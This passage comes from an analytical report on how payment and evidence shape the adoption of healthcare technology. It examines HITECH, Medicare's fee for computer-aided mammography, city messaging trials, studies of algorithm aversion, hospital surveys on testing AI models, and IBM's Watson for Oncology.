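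So HITECH is good evidence that payment drives adoption, but the electronic records it paid for weren't known to be a bad tool. In the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*, Adler-Milstein said the program might not feel like money well spent at the time but would a decade later.

The federal government paid US hospitals $21.8 billion to get this result, and 98% of them took part, according to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* (2026). That is around $5 million for each hospital in Adler-Milstein and Jha's eligible group. Office-based doctors and other providers received another $16.2 billion, and 60% of those eligible took part.

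To get the money, a hospital had to show "meaningful use" by reaching set thresholds for a list of functions, such as collecting certain data or sending secure messages. It didn't have to show that patients did better. Critics called this a "check the box" programme. Hospitals largely did what it paid them to do, but it did little for advanced functions such as order entry and using data to guide decisions. The thresholds also make the natural experiment harder to interpret, because hospitals may have responded to the government's apparent endorsement as well as to its money.

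Payment didn't remove every obstacle to adoption. Small, rural and independent hospitals adopted electronic records more slowly than large urban ones, according to *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records* (2026). More than 90% of hospitals now have electronic records, but gaps remain in the more complete functions.

### Medicare starts paying for computer-aided mammography

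Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs a closer look. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, based largely on tests in which the software marked known cancers on selected images. Three years later, radiologists were using it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms.

Medicare began paying extra for CAD on 1 April 2001, so the figure for 2001 below includes nine months of the payment. Accounts of the change date it to 2000, when Congress passed the law, or to 2002, when CAD got its own billing code. The Health Care Financing Administration's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001) set the initial payment at an extra $15 for film mammograms that were converted to digital form and analysed for abnormalities. The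 Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Medicare Intermediary Manual* (2001) introduced that code from 1 January 2002, to be billed in addition to the ordinary mammogram. Medicare paid $17.14 for CAD in 2002 and $19.13 from March 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003).

| Year | Screening mammograms of Medicare patients read with CAD |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% |
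| 2003 | 26.9% |
| 2004 | 39% |
| 2008 | 74% |

The figures for 2001 and 2003 come from research by Joshua Fenton and colleagues on women aged 68 to 89, which Health Imaging's *AIM* reported in 2010. The later figures come from national Medicare claims in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010). The two sets cover slightly different groups of women, but the difference is far too small to explain a rise from about one in twenty to three in four.

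Nobody can say how much of this growth the payment caused, because there is no comparison group of radiologists who weren't paid for using CAD. New products often start slowly, and CAD was already spreading a little by 2001, when about 10% of mammography facilities had it three years after its approval. Clinics were also moving from film to digital mammography during these years, and digital images can go straight into the software without being scanned. In one large group of registries, the share of screening mammograms that were both digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, and the switch to digital must account for some of that rise.

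Fenton and colleagues write that the software's makers saw Medicare coverage as critical to early marketing and lobbied Congress for it. Members of Congress may have feared appearing to deny women an advance against breast cancer. Congress had also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it had no independent body to judge the medical evidence. Medicare, which might have limited adoption, was acting on a law that vendors had helped to bring about. When Medicare's own officials could decide, they sometimes asked for proof, as when they declined to cover virtual colonoscopy.

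### What CAD did for radiologists

Early results were mixed, so a clinic that bought CAD in 2002 was not ignoring clear evidence against it. One of the highest reported gains was a 19.5% increase in cancers found, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* describes a large British trial in which one reader with CAD did about as well as two without it. Two people normally read each mammogram in Britain, so the software could save a radiologist's time there even if it found no more cancers.

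The evidence for CAD got much worse in April 2007, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* published results from 43 American facilities that had screened 222,135 women between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities installed CAD during that time. Afterwards, their specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Radiologists found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, up from 4.15. Sensitivity (the share of women with cancer whom radiologists correctly flagged) rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so the study was too small to show whether the gain was real or due to chance.

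A larger comparison published in 2015 addressed two possible objections to these findings, that these radiologists were new to the software and that they were mostly reading film. It used registries in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded research network, and covered digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD (495,818 mammograms) | Without CAD (129,807 mammograms) |
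|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change the result. The women weren't assigned at random, and radiologists may have used CAD on harder cases, although the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and time since the last mammogram. The 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, but the researchers advise caution about this result because it covers only part of the sample. On the evidence as a whole, CAD made little difference to accuracy in ordinary American practice, and it's not clear that it did harm.

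The number of false marks helps to explain why. Even if CAD found one extra cancer for every 1,000 women screened, as its strongest supporters believed, it would also put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's images, and the radiologist would have to pick out the one that mattered. Some radiologists also seem to take the absence of a mark as reassurance. In an earlier experiment, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it.

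Some experts still thought CAD had benefits to weigh against its harms. In an editorial accompanying Fenton's 2010 research, Karla Kerlikowske estimated that using CAD on 100,000 women would find 50 more cancers but also cause 1,190 more false alarms and 80 more biopsies of healthy women. Some women might accept that trade-off. But Kerlikowske cited CAD as an example of a technology that spread before the evidence supported it, and urged doctors to ask for more proof than federal approval.

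### What happened after the evidence turned

Adoption did the opposite of what the assumption predicts. Hardly anyone used CAD between 1998 and 2001, when the published results were most encouraging. Use passed 70% in the year after the 2007 results, and UCLA Health's *Jonsson Comprehensive Cancer Center researcher urges caution on AI in mammography* puts the share of imaging facilities using it at more than 92% by 2016. The 2007 results clearly didn't reverse the growth, though the yearly figures are too sparse to show whether the results slowed it a little.

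At least one insurer, ODS in Oregon, stopped paying for CAD because of the 2007 results but then changed its mind, according to AuntMinnie's *Oregon CAD flare-up subsides, but questions remain*. Medicare kept paying, but its fee had fallen to about $7 a mammogram by 2015, while many private insurers paid more than $20. Together, Medicare and private insurers were spending over $400 million a year on CAD.

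A clinic's income from CAD explains part of this. At the 2003 rate, a clinic that read 5,000 Medicare mammograms a year with the software would have earned about $96,000 from the extra fee, whether or not the software found any more cancers. In terms of the rule for one buyer, S was positive, the errors cost the clinic little, and the clinic couldn't easily tell from its own readings that detection hadn't improved. Reviewers list profitability among the reasons clinics used CAD, along with the time it saved and the belief that it found more cancers, so money wasn't every clinic's motive. In 2008, private offices used CAD on 81% of Medicare screening mammograms and hospitals on 70%, a gap consistent with a modest role for profit at most.

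The separate payment ended on 1 January 2017. Elmore and Lee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, give 2018 as the year Medicare stopped paying, but the billing notices point to the earlier date. The insurer EmblemHealth (2016) told doctors that the CAD codes would be deleted on that date and folded into the mammogram codes. A Medicare notice, MLN Matters' *Replacement of Mammography HCPCS Codes* (2017), shows that the 2017 codes already covered CAD "when performed" and that only the code numbers changed in 2018. From 2017, then, Medicare paid a clinic the same amount for a mammogram whether or not it ran the software.

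CPT Assistant's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016), from the American Medical Association's guide to its billing codes, explains that radiologists now typically used CAD with mammography, so the single codes reflected the current standard of care. The stated reason for ending CAD's separate fee was therefore its wide adoption, not poor results.

This should have been a second natural experiment, with clinics starting to switch CAD off in 2017 if only the fee had kept it in use. But the same change removed the data that would show whether they did. Researchers had measured CAD use by counting its billing codes, and a code that covers the software "when performed" is the same whether or not a clinic uses it. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Mississippi's *Computer-Aided Detection in Conjunction with Digitized Screen-Film Mammography or Full-Field Digital Mammography* still used the combined codes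 when it was last reviewed in November 2025. A 2019 review of CAD in clinics described American use as stable, but it may have relied mainly on older figures. The best guess is that use didn't collapse, because clinics had already bought the software and use had kept growing while Medicare cut the fee by more than half. Payment seems to have mattered more for getting CAD into clinics than for keeping it there.

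### Better software without the fee

Newer mammography software uses deep learning, in which a program learns from example images what cancer looks like, instead of relying on features specified by engineers. It has often done better than traditional CAD. Radiology Business' *10 clues suggest scope, shape of AI's future in mammography* describes a review by Columbia University researchers in which the newer tools reduced both unnecessary callbacks and the number of cancers that appeared between screenings. The reviewers attributed the tools' slow adoption mostly to high cost, along with ethical and legal concerns. The imaging industry's *2023 Industry Perceptions Survey on AI Adoption and Return on Investment* reports that payment from insurers "remains elusive".

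CAD had a dedicated fee and reached three-quarters of Medicare screening mammograms within about seven years, while the newer, better tools have mostly had no such fee. The comparison is uneven because the newer tools have had less time, and radiologists who remember CAD may be more sceptical than they were in 2001, which would be a delayed effect of its poor performance. Some of the delay may also be justified caution. But a forecaster who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly expected the newer tools to spread faster.

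Elmore and Lee want Medicare to pay for AI in imaging only when it improves patient outcomes, not just its scores in artificial tests. Under such a rule, payment would speed the adoption of good tools and slow that of bad ones. HITECH and the CAD fee instead paid for installation and use, and hospitals and clinics installed and used the tools.

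## Experiments and surveys on how buyers and users respond to evidence

Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided mammography without any change in the software. The closest thing to a test that changes only what buyers know involved city governments choosing the wording of letters and emails rather than buying software.

### Cities that had tested the change themselves

The Behavioural Insights Team is a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. Between 2015 and 2019, its North American office helped US cities run randomised trials of small changes to the messages they send residents. In one trial, the city sent some people with overdue traffic fines the usual letter and others a simplified one, then compared how many paid within three months. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 of these trials in 30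 cities. They asked each city department whether it had used the new version after the trial, and got an answer for every trial after a year of emails and phone calls.

The cities had adopted the tested change in 20 cases (27%). In a shorter brief with the same title, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) give the counts by trial result, along with the predictions of 118 researchers, officials and others.

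| Trial result | Trials | Changes adopted | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 16 | 4 (25%) | 11% |
| Positive, not statistically significant | 24 | 6 (25%) | 23% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 33 | 10 (30%) | 47% |

The size of the effect mattered a little more. Cities adopted 38% of the changes with effects in the top third and 17% of those in the bottom third, but with so few trials that gap could be due to chance. The weak response doesn't seem to be due to staff not knowing the results. The Behavioural Insights Team had given each city a short report and a presentation. Years later, staff said they remembered the result in 15 cases, and they were right in 14 of them.

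Whether the city already sent the message did predict adoption. In 21 trials the city had changed the wording of an existing letter or email, and it kept the new wording in 14 of them (67%). In the other 52 the message was new, and cities kept only 6 (12%). The experts had expected a much smaller gap, 41% against 30%. The actual gap was just as large for emails as for paper, so printing costs don't explain it, and it also appeared among trials within the same city.

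DellaVigna and colleagues argue that inertia explains why cities adopted changes to existing mailings more often than new ones. A city that mails a tax reminder every year has someone whose job is to send it, and that person only needs to paste in the better wording. Nobody has that job after a one-off mailing. In the trials of new messages, the cities that didn't adopt the message sent nothing afterward.

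The trial results seem to have mattered where this obstacle was absent. Among the 21 existing messages, cities adopted 90% of the changes with a statistically significant benefit and 45% of the rest, or 9 of 10 and 5 of 11. Subtracting these from the totals shows that cities adopted 1 of the 23 new messages with a significant benefit and 5 of the other 29. Two of the changes that cities did not adopt had improved the outcome by more than 20 percentage points. The groups are small, but they suggest that evidence influences which version of an existing practice an organisation uses and has little influence on whether it starts something new.

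Another explanation is that officials didn't put much weight on the results. DellaVigna and colleagues fitted a model in which officials combine a trial's result with what they believed before:

new belief = w × trial result + (1 − w) × old belief, where w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₛ²)

σ₀ is how unsure the officials were beforehand and σₛ is the trial's statistical error. The estimate of w for the median trial is 0.13. An official who expected a change to help by 0.4 percentage points, and then saw a trial in which it helped by 10, would now expect about 1.6. However, the researchers couldn't observe what officials believed, so a low w may just be inertia under another name. When they asked city officials what would help them adopt successful changes, the officials put priority from their leaders first and rated stronger evidence near the bottom.

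### Mayors who heard about the research

An experiment in Brazil found a clearer response. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 38% came. When the researchers surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later, about 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending such letters, and attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points.

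In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, Hjort and colleagues offered to sell the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a study. They changed their beliefs more when the study had a large sample, although about a quarter didn't change their beliefs at all.

Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who heard good news about a policy with mayors who didn't, while DellaVigna and colleagues compared cities that knew their own results were good with cities that knew theirs were bad. Information can make a policy more likely by bringing it to a leader's attention, even if the leader would have reacted much the same to a weaker result. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation without evidence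 might have worked as well. They also didn't show any mayors research finding that the letters fail, so their experiment can't show whether bad results deter leaders.

The audience also differed. Brazilian mayors have a lot of personal power over local policy, whereas the American trials usually involved departmental staff who would have needed their leaders' backing to start a new mailing. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, the session appeared to be far more persuasive to municipalities that already sent a letter than to those that didn't, but that estimate is imprecise and a different model fits the data about as well.

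In some ways, evidence could change practice more easily in the American trials than it can in software purchasing. The changes cost little, the city had tested them on its own residents, and lawyers and communications staff had already approved them. A hospital that reads a study of a sepsis alert has to decide whether another hospital's patients are like its own, and switching products may take years. If results had so little effect on letters, there is little reason to expect published accuracy studies to have a strong effect on software contracts.

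But a city that keeps a poorly worded letter does little harm, and buyers may take evidence more seriously when a mistake could kill a patient or lead to a lawsuit. Companies might also respond more than cities because they lose money on products that don't work. The experts DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed expected them to, but there is no comprehensive record of what companies do after their own experiments. The finding about inertia probably applies to decision tools better than the finding about results does, since hospitals also find it easier to switch on a feature of software they already have than to bring in a new product.

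### People who see an algorithm make mistakes

The best experimental support for the assumption comes from individual users. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real past applicants had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten applicants.

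The model forecast better than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted how well business students would do, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked US states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. Across the studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both the model and a human make forecasts saw the model do better. Even they bet on the model less often than people who had never seen its forecasts, although in one of the four studies that allow the comparison the difference could be due to chance.

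Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it in all four of those studies, while seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people forgive their own and other people's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

Visible errors do make people less willing to use a tool, as the assumption requires. But the assumption also requires buyers to compare a tool with their current method and wait if the tool is worse, and these participants rejected a tool that was better than what they chose instead. They penalised the model for being imperfect, and in the airline task even halving its error wasn't enough to win them back. Buyers who reacted this way would be slow to adopt good tools as well as bad ones, and greater accuracy would speed up adoption only if the remaining errors became too rare for people to notice.

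Aversion to algorithms is also fairly easy to get around. A follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Sepsis alerts and pretrial risk scores leave the final decision to a person, which may make them easier to accept.

People who haven't yet seen a mistake tend to trust algorithms more than they trust other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound off the truth. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced it and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. They measured how far each person moved:

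weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, the researchers expected participants to rely more on advice from people.

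The two sets of results are consistent. As Logg and colleagues point out, the people in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no forecasts, also chose the model more often than the human. People seem to start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it fail. An organisation usually signs a contract before its staff have seen the tool fail on their own cases, so at that point its managers are more like Logg's participants than like those of Dietvorst's who had watched 15 forecasts miss by varying amounts.

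National security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. A hospital's doctors may therefore be more sceptical of a tool than the managers who buy it, whether or not they have good reason to be.

Accuracy figures can also change people's choices before they have any experience of a tool. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge concluded in 2019 that patients always prefer a human medical provider to an AI one. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that this was true only when the two had equally good records. Patients who knew that the AI did better clearly preferred it. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people divided about equally between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm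 when they learned something about it, but many others ignored the information.

Users don't always reject a bad tool. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used vital signs and lab results to judge how worried they should be about each of ten patients. In some conditions, an AI program also predicted the chance of an emergency, annotated the data, or did both. Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. Wrong predictions made it worse, by more than 100% on the researchers' measure when the predictions were most wrong. Participants mostly went along with the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, even when the annotations next to it didn't support it.

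Feedback may explain part of the difference from Dietvorst's studies, whose participants learned the right answer after every forecast. On a hospital ward the answer may come hours later or never, and users won't distrust a tool because of errors they can't recognise.

### Whether users' distrust reaches the buyer

Users who lose trust in a tool can slow its adoption only if the person who signs the contract finds out and cares. Dietvorst and colleagues found one reason to doubt that the buyer will care. Their participants were more willing to bet on a model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own. This is weak evidence because it compares two separate experiments, but it suggests that people dislike an algorithm most when it threatens to replace their own judgement. An executive buying software for hospital wards is choosing between the software and somebody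 else's judgement, and so may object to it less than the staff who would use it.

Users can also ignore a tool without saying so. Judges often depart from pretrial risk scores while their courts go on using them. The management researcher Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, in an article for Warwick Business School, describes managers who trust their own expertise over an AI tool and pay lip service to it while working as before. In at least one organisation, senior managers were unaware of this distrust, credited the tool with good results the staff had achieved without it, and made the staff redundant.

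Complaints sometimes reach decision-makers, as the nurses' did at Michigan Medicine, but those led only to a pause in the sepsis alerts. Dietvorst's result is therefore probably more useful for forecasting reliance than adoption, and more useful for forecasting contract renewals than new contracts.

### How many hospitals test their models

Buyers can test a tool on their own past cases instead of waiting for complaints. The American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey asks US hospitals whether they do. Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed the 2023 answers of 2,425 hospitals and found that about 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of those, only 61% had tested the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to test on their own data if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system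 or built their own models.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) added the next year's survey answers. The figures on testing cover only hospitals that use predictive AI models.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive models within the records system | 66% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
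| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Hospitals are testing models more thoroughly, which should help buyers notice bad tools. But if 71% of US hospitals use models and 29% of those haven't tested most of their models for accuracy, about one hospital in five relies largely on the developers' claims. In 2024, 15% of the hospitals with models didn't know whether anyone had tested them for accuracy, although the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's technology. Only about half of hospitals responded, and hospitals may exaggerate how careful they are.

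The survey also doesn't ask whether the testing came before or after the model went live, or what the hospital did if the model failed. Two-thirds of the hospitals with models had a predictive AI committee or task force responsible for evaluating them, so there is often someone who could refuse a bad model. How often these committees do so is unknown.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) links testing to the speed of later adoption. The study looked at which hospitals had added generative AI, the kind that writes text, to their records systems by 2024. It also counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) each hospital applied to most or all of its existing predictive models.

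| Checks on existing models | Already using generative AI | Planning to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Among hospitals that already used generative AI or planned to within a year, those that did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to have started using it than those that did one, after adjusting for things such as size and ownership. This is some of the clearest evidence for the weak form of the assumption, because hospitals with the means to check a tool seem to have held off a little longer. But the delay looks short, as about 80% of both groups expected to be using generative AI within a year. The hospitals that did no checks were the slowest of all, perhaps because they had less money and fewer technical staff. The survey can't show that checking caused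 any of these differences.

A hospital's records supplier was a better predictor of AI adoption than its testing. Hospitals that used Epic were 22 points more likely than those that used Oracle to have generative AI or plan it within a year, after similar adjustments. The unadjusted gap was larger for predictive models. In 2024, 90% of hospitals with the leading supplier used them, compared with 50% of the rest. Epic's customers tend to be bigger and richer, which explains some of that gap. The rest looks like the pattern with the American cities' letters, where organisations adopted what fitted into something they were already running.

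By 2025, more US hospitals were using generative AI than their plans had implied. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% were using it, compared with 32% a year earlier. The new figure includes AI outside the records system, which the old one left out. The like-for-like figure is 61%, still above the 56% implied by hospitals' plans. Richwine and colleagues write that generative AI has spread faster than electronic records did when the government was paying hospitals to install them.

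Hospitals' use of AI in 2025 partly fits the idea that organisations start with safer tasks. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was drafting notes from recordings of appointments, and a doctor can correct a draft before signing it. Only 41% used AI to recommend treatments. However, 70% used it to predict which inpatients were at risk, a category that includes sepsis alerts, so most hospitals were willing to use AI for a task where errors can be dangerous.

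### What one hospital found when it tested

A hospital can record a tool as "tested for accuracy" after a very weak test. Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent more than 11 months watching a leading US hospital evaluate five AI tools for radiology. They sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews. In her article for Warwick Business School, Lifshitz-Assaf writes that the managers wanted to be thorough but at first didn't know what to ask. The managers relied heavily on AUC.

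AUC depends on someone deciding the correct answer for each case, which developers call the ground truth. For a tumour, the ground truth could be a biopsy result or the opinion of whoever looked at the image for the developer. If that person was often wrong, a tool can reproduce the same mistakes and still get a high AUC. AUC also doesn't show whether the tool is better than the radiologists who would use it.

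The hospital's specialists then built their own sets of cases, with answers they trusted, and ran the tools on them. The results often conflicted with the accuracy the developers had claimed. A closer look showed that the developers' answers didn't reflect how experts diagnose in practice.

So buyers can find hidden errors before they adopt a tool, but this hospital had some of the best radiologists in the country and spent most of a year testing five products, which a small rural hospital can't do. Lifshitz-Assaf writes that most organisations don't test this rigorously. The survey figures aren't evidence against this, because they don't separate hospitals that reused the developer's answers from those that produced their own.

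## Two case histories: Watson for Oncology and the Veterans Affairs health record

Two well-documented cases follow what happened in the years after someone bought a tool that performed badly, which surveys of hospitals don't do. IBM sold Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, to hospitals in several countries in the mid-2010s and gave it up a few years later. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 medical centres, began replacing its health record in 2020, halted in 2023 after the new system had harmed patients, and resumed in 2026. Neither case has a comparison group, so we can't tell from them how fast a better product would have spread. But many of the people who built, bought and used these products explained their decisions, some of them in documents they didn't expect outsiders to read.

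### Training on invented patients

Watson began as a program that answered quiz questions, and in 2011 it beat two champions of the American television show *Jeopardy!* In 2012 IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, whose specialists would train Watson to recommend treatments. A doctor elsewhere would enter a patient's details, and the software would label each possible treatment as recommended, worth considering or not recommended.

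Much of what outsiders know about the training comes from STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). Its reporters saw parts of two slide presentations from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, an oncologist who was deputy health chief of IBM's Watson Health division. The team started with records of past patients, but IBM switched to "synthetic" cases, which the hospital's doctors and IBM's engineers made up. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors taught Watson which treatment to recommend. By July 2017 the number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM had chosen these numbers without advice from statisticians.

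Memorial Sloan Kettering trained Watson on invented patients because cancer treatment changes quickly, and software that learns from old records may learn outdated treatments. Some outside experts told STAT that invented cases could work if they resembled real ones, but wanted evidence that they did. The method made Watson's advice reflect the preferences of a few New York specialists, who sometimes departed from national guidelines. Doctors abroad complained that the advice often didn't suit their patients.

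A hospital considering buying Watson would have had trouble finding this out. In February 2017 IBM's website implied that the software compared each patient with thousands of historical cases. In 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, was still telling audiences that Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's patient data. Buyers can misjudge a tool because its errors are hard to see, but here the vendor also misinformed them about how it had built the tool.

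### MD Anderson's $62 million

From 2012, IBM also worked with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a separate Watson-based product that started with leukaemia. Auditors from the University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, reported that the centre had spent about $62 million on it by the time IBM's contract lapsed in 2016. Doctors there never used the product to treat patients. Healthcare Dive, summarising a 2017 *Forbes* article, reports that the project fell short of its goals and that MD Anderson was looking for other contractors who might replace IBM.

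MD Anderson seems to have behaved as a careful buyer would under the assumption. It had the expertise to judge the tool, tried it, and didn't put it into live use. But poor performance may have been only one of several reasons for stopping. The auditors were reviewing contracts and invoices, and said they were giving no opinion on whether the software worked. MD Anderson had also moved to a new records system that the tool wasn't connected to. IBM maintained that the project had been a success and that MD Anderson could have deployed the tool.

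Nor did the failure in Houston end sales of Watson for Oncology, which IBM was by then promoting to hospitals around the world.

### What agreement with doctors can show

IBM started selling Watson for Oncology in Asia a few years after the 2012 deal, when it had trained the software on only a handful of cancers. It offered customers evidence mainly from "concordance" studies, which measure how often Watson's advice matches what a hospital's own doctors chose. Hospitals that used Watson ran many of these studies.

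| Hospital | Patients | Agreement with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Manipal, Bengaluru, India | 638 with breast cancer | 93% |
| Gachon Gil, Incheon, South Korea | 656 with colon cancer | 49%, or 66% if "for consideration" counts |
| Gachon Gil, Incheon, South Korea | 65 with advanced stomach cancer | 42%, or 88% if "for consideration" counts |
| A Chinese hospital | 362 with seven types of cancer | From 12% (stomach) to 96% (ovary) |

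The counting rule makes a large difference. Watson could list several treatments as worth considering, so a doctor's choice had a good chance of being on the list. Counting those treatments doubled the agreement for stomach cancer at Gachon Gil. The Indian figure of 93% also counts them, and it comes from a second review. The hospital's doctors reconsidered every case where they and Watson had differed, because some treatments had become available since the original decision. Agreement was 73% before that review.

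Even if the 93% agreement rate were accurate, it wouldn't show that Watson helps anyone, since a tool that always agreed with its users would score 100% and change no decisions. The rate also doesn't measure whether Watson or the doctors were right when they disagreed. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that doctors choose the best treatment for 80 patients out of 100, and that Watson agrees with them on 93. Watson chooses the best treatment for 87 patients if it is right in all seven disagreements, but for only 73 if the doctors are right in all seven.

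High agreement might still have some value. If Watson could reach in seconds the answer that a panel of specialists takes hours to reach, it would save time and might help hospitals that have no such panel. But it would help those hospitals only if its answers were correct there, and nobody ran the comparison in places without specialists. Vincent The of MRDM, a Dutch company that was helping IBM introduce Watson in the Netherlands, told STAT that his company wasn't interested in concordance. MRDM wanted to know whether Watson would challenge doctors' thinking, and judged that it wasn't yet good enough.

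Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, since the local doctors may be wrong, but buyers could act on it. In one clear case, a hospital in Denmark tested Watson on its own patients and dropped it after its oncologists found that they agreed with it only about a third of the time.

### "For marketing"

Norden's slides were much more critical of the product than IBM was in public, and they included several examples of unsafe advice. In one, Watson suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug's label warns that it can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this case was part of system testing and didn't involve a real patient. STAT found no mention in the slides of anyone being harmed.

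Norden also wrote that the design of the concordance studies made bad results unlikely. He expected sophisticated customers to want a forward-looking study of whether Watson improved care or cut costs, and he doubted Watson would do either. But he advised that running a rigorous study while IBM was selling the product could be "embarrassing at best" and seriously damage the business at worst. This is indirect evidence for the assumption, because Norden evidently thought customers would react to a bad result. It also shows how a vendor can avoid that reaction by not running the study.

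Some customers already knew that the product performed poorly. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM that it was useless for most cases, and that the hospital had bought it "for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision".

The remark is rare direct evidence about B, the benefit unrelated to accuracy in the rule for one buyer. Usually an outsider can only guess that a hospital wanted to look modern. But this is one doctor's account, and whoever signed the contract may have seen the purchase differently. By the same account, the hospital was also paying for what Watson might become, so a buyer who expects a product to improve quickly may adopt it while it is still bad.

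IBM called STAT's article neither accurate nor timely (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). It said it had released 11 updates in the past year, adding national guidelines for several cancers, and that Watson was now trained on 13 cancers. Its oncology and genomics products were in use at 230 hospitals and had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, almost double the number at the end of 2017.

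The 230 hospitals therefore include users of a genomics product, so fewer may have used Watson for Oncology. The patient figure averages about 365 per hospital since the start, which isn't many for a tool meant to advise on everyday cancer care. Still, if IBM's figures are right, the number of patients grew by nearly 42,000 between the end of 2017 and July 2018, even though STAT had published its first critical investigation in September 2017.

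### How the product ended

IBM had stopped selling Watson for Oncology by 2021. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the data and software of its Watson Health division to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, for more than $1 billion, according to press reports. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health companies to build up the division.

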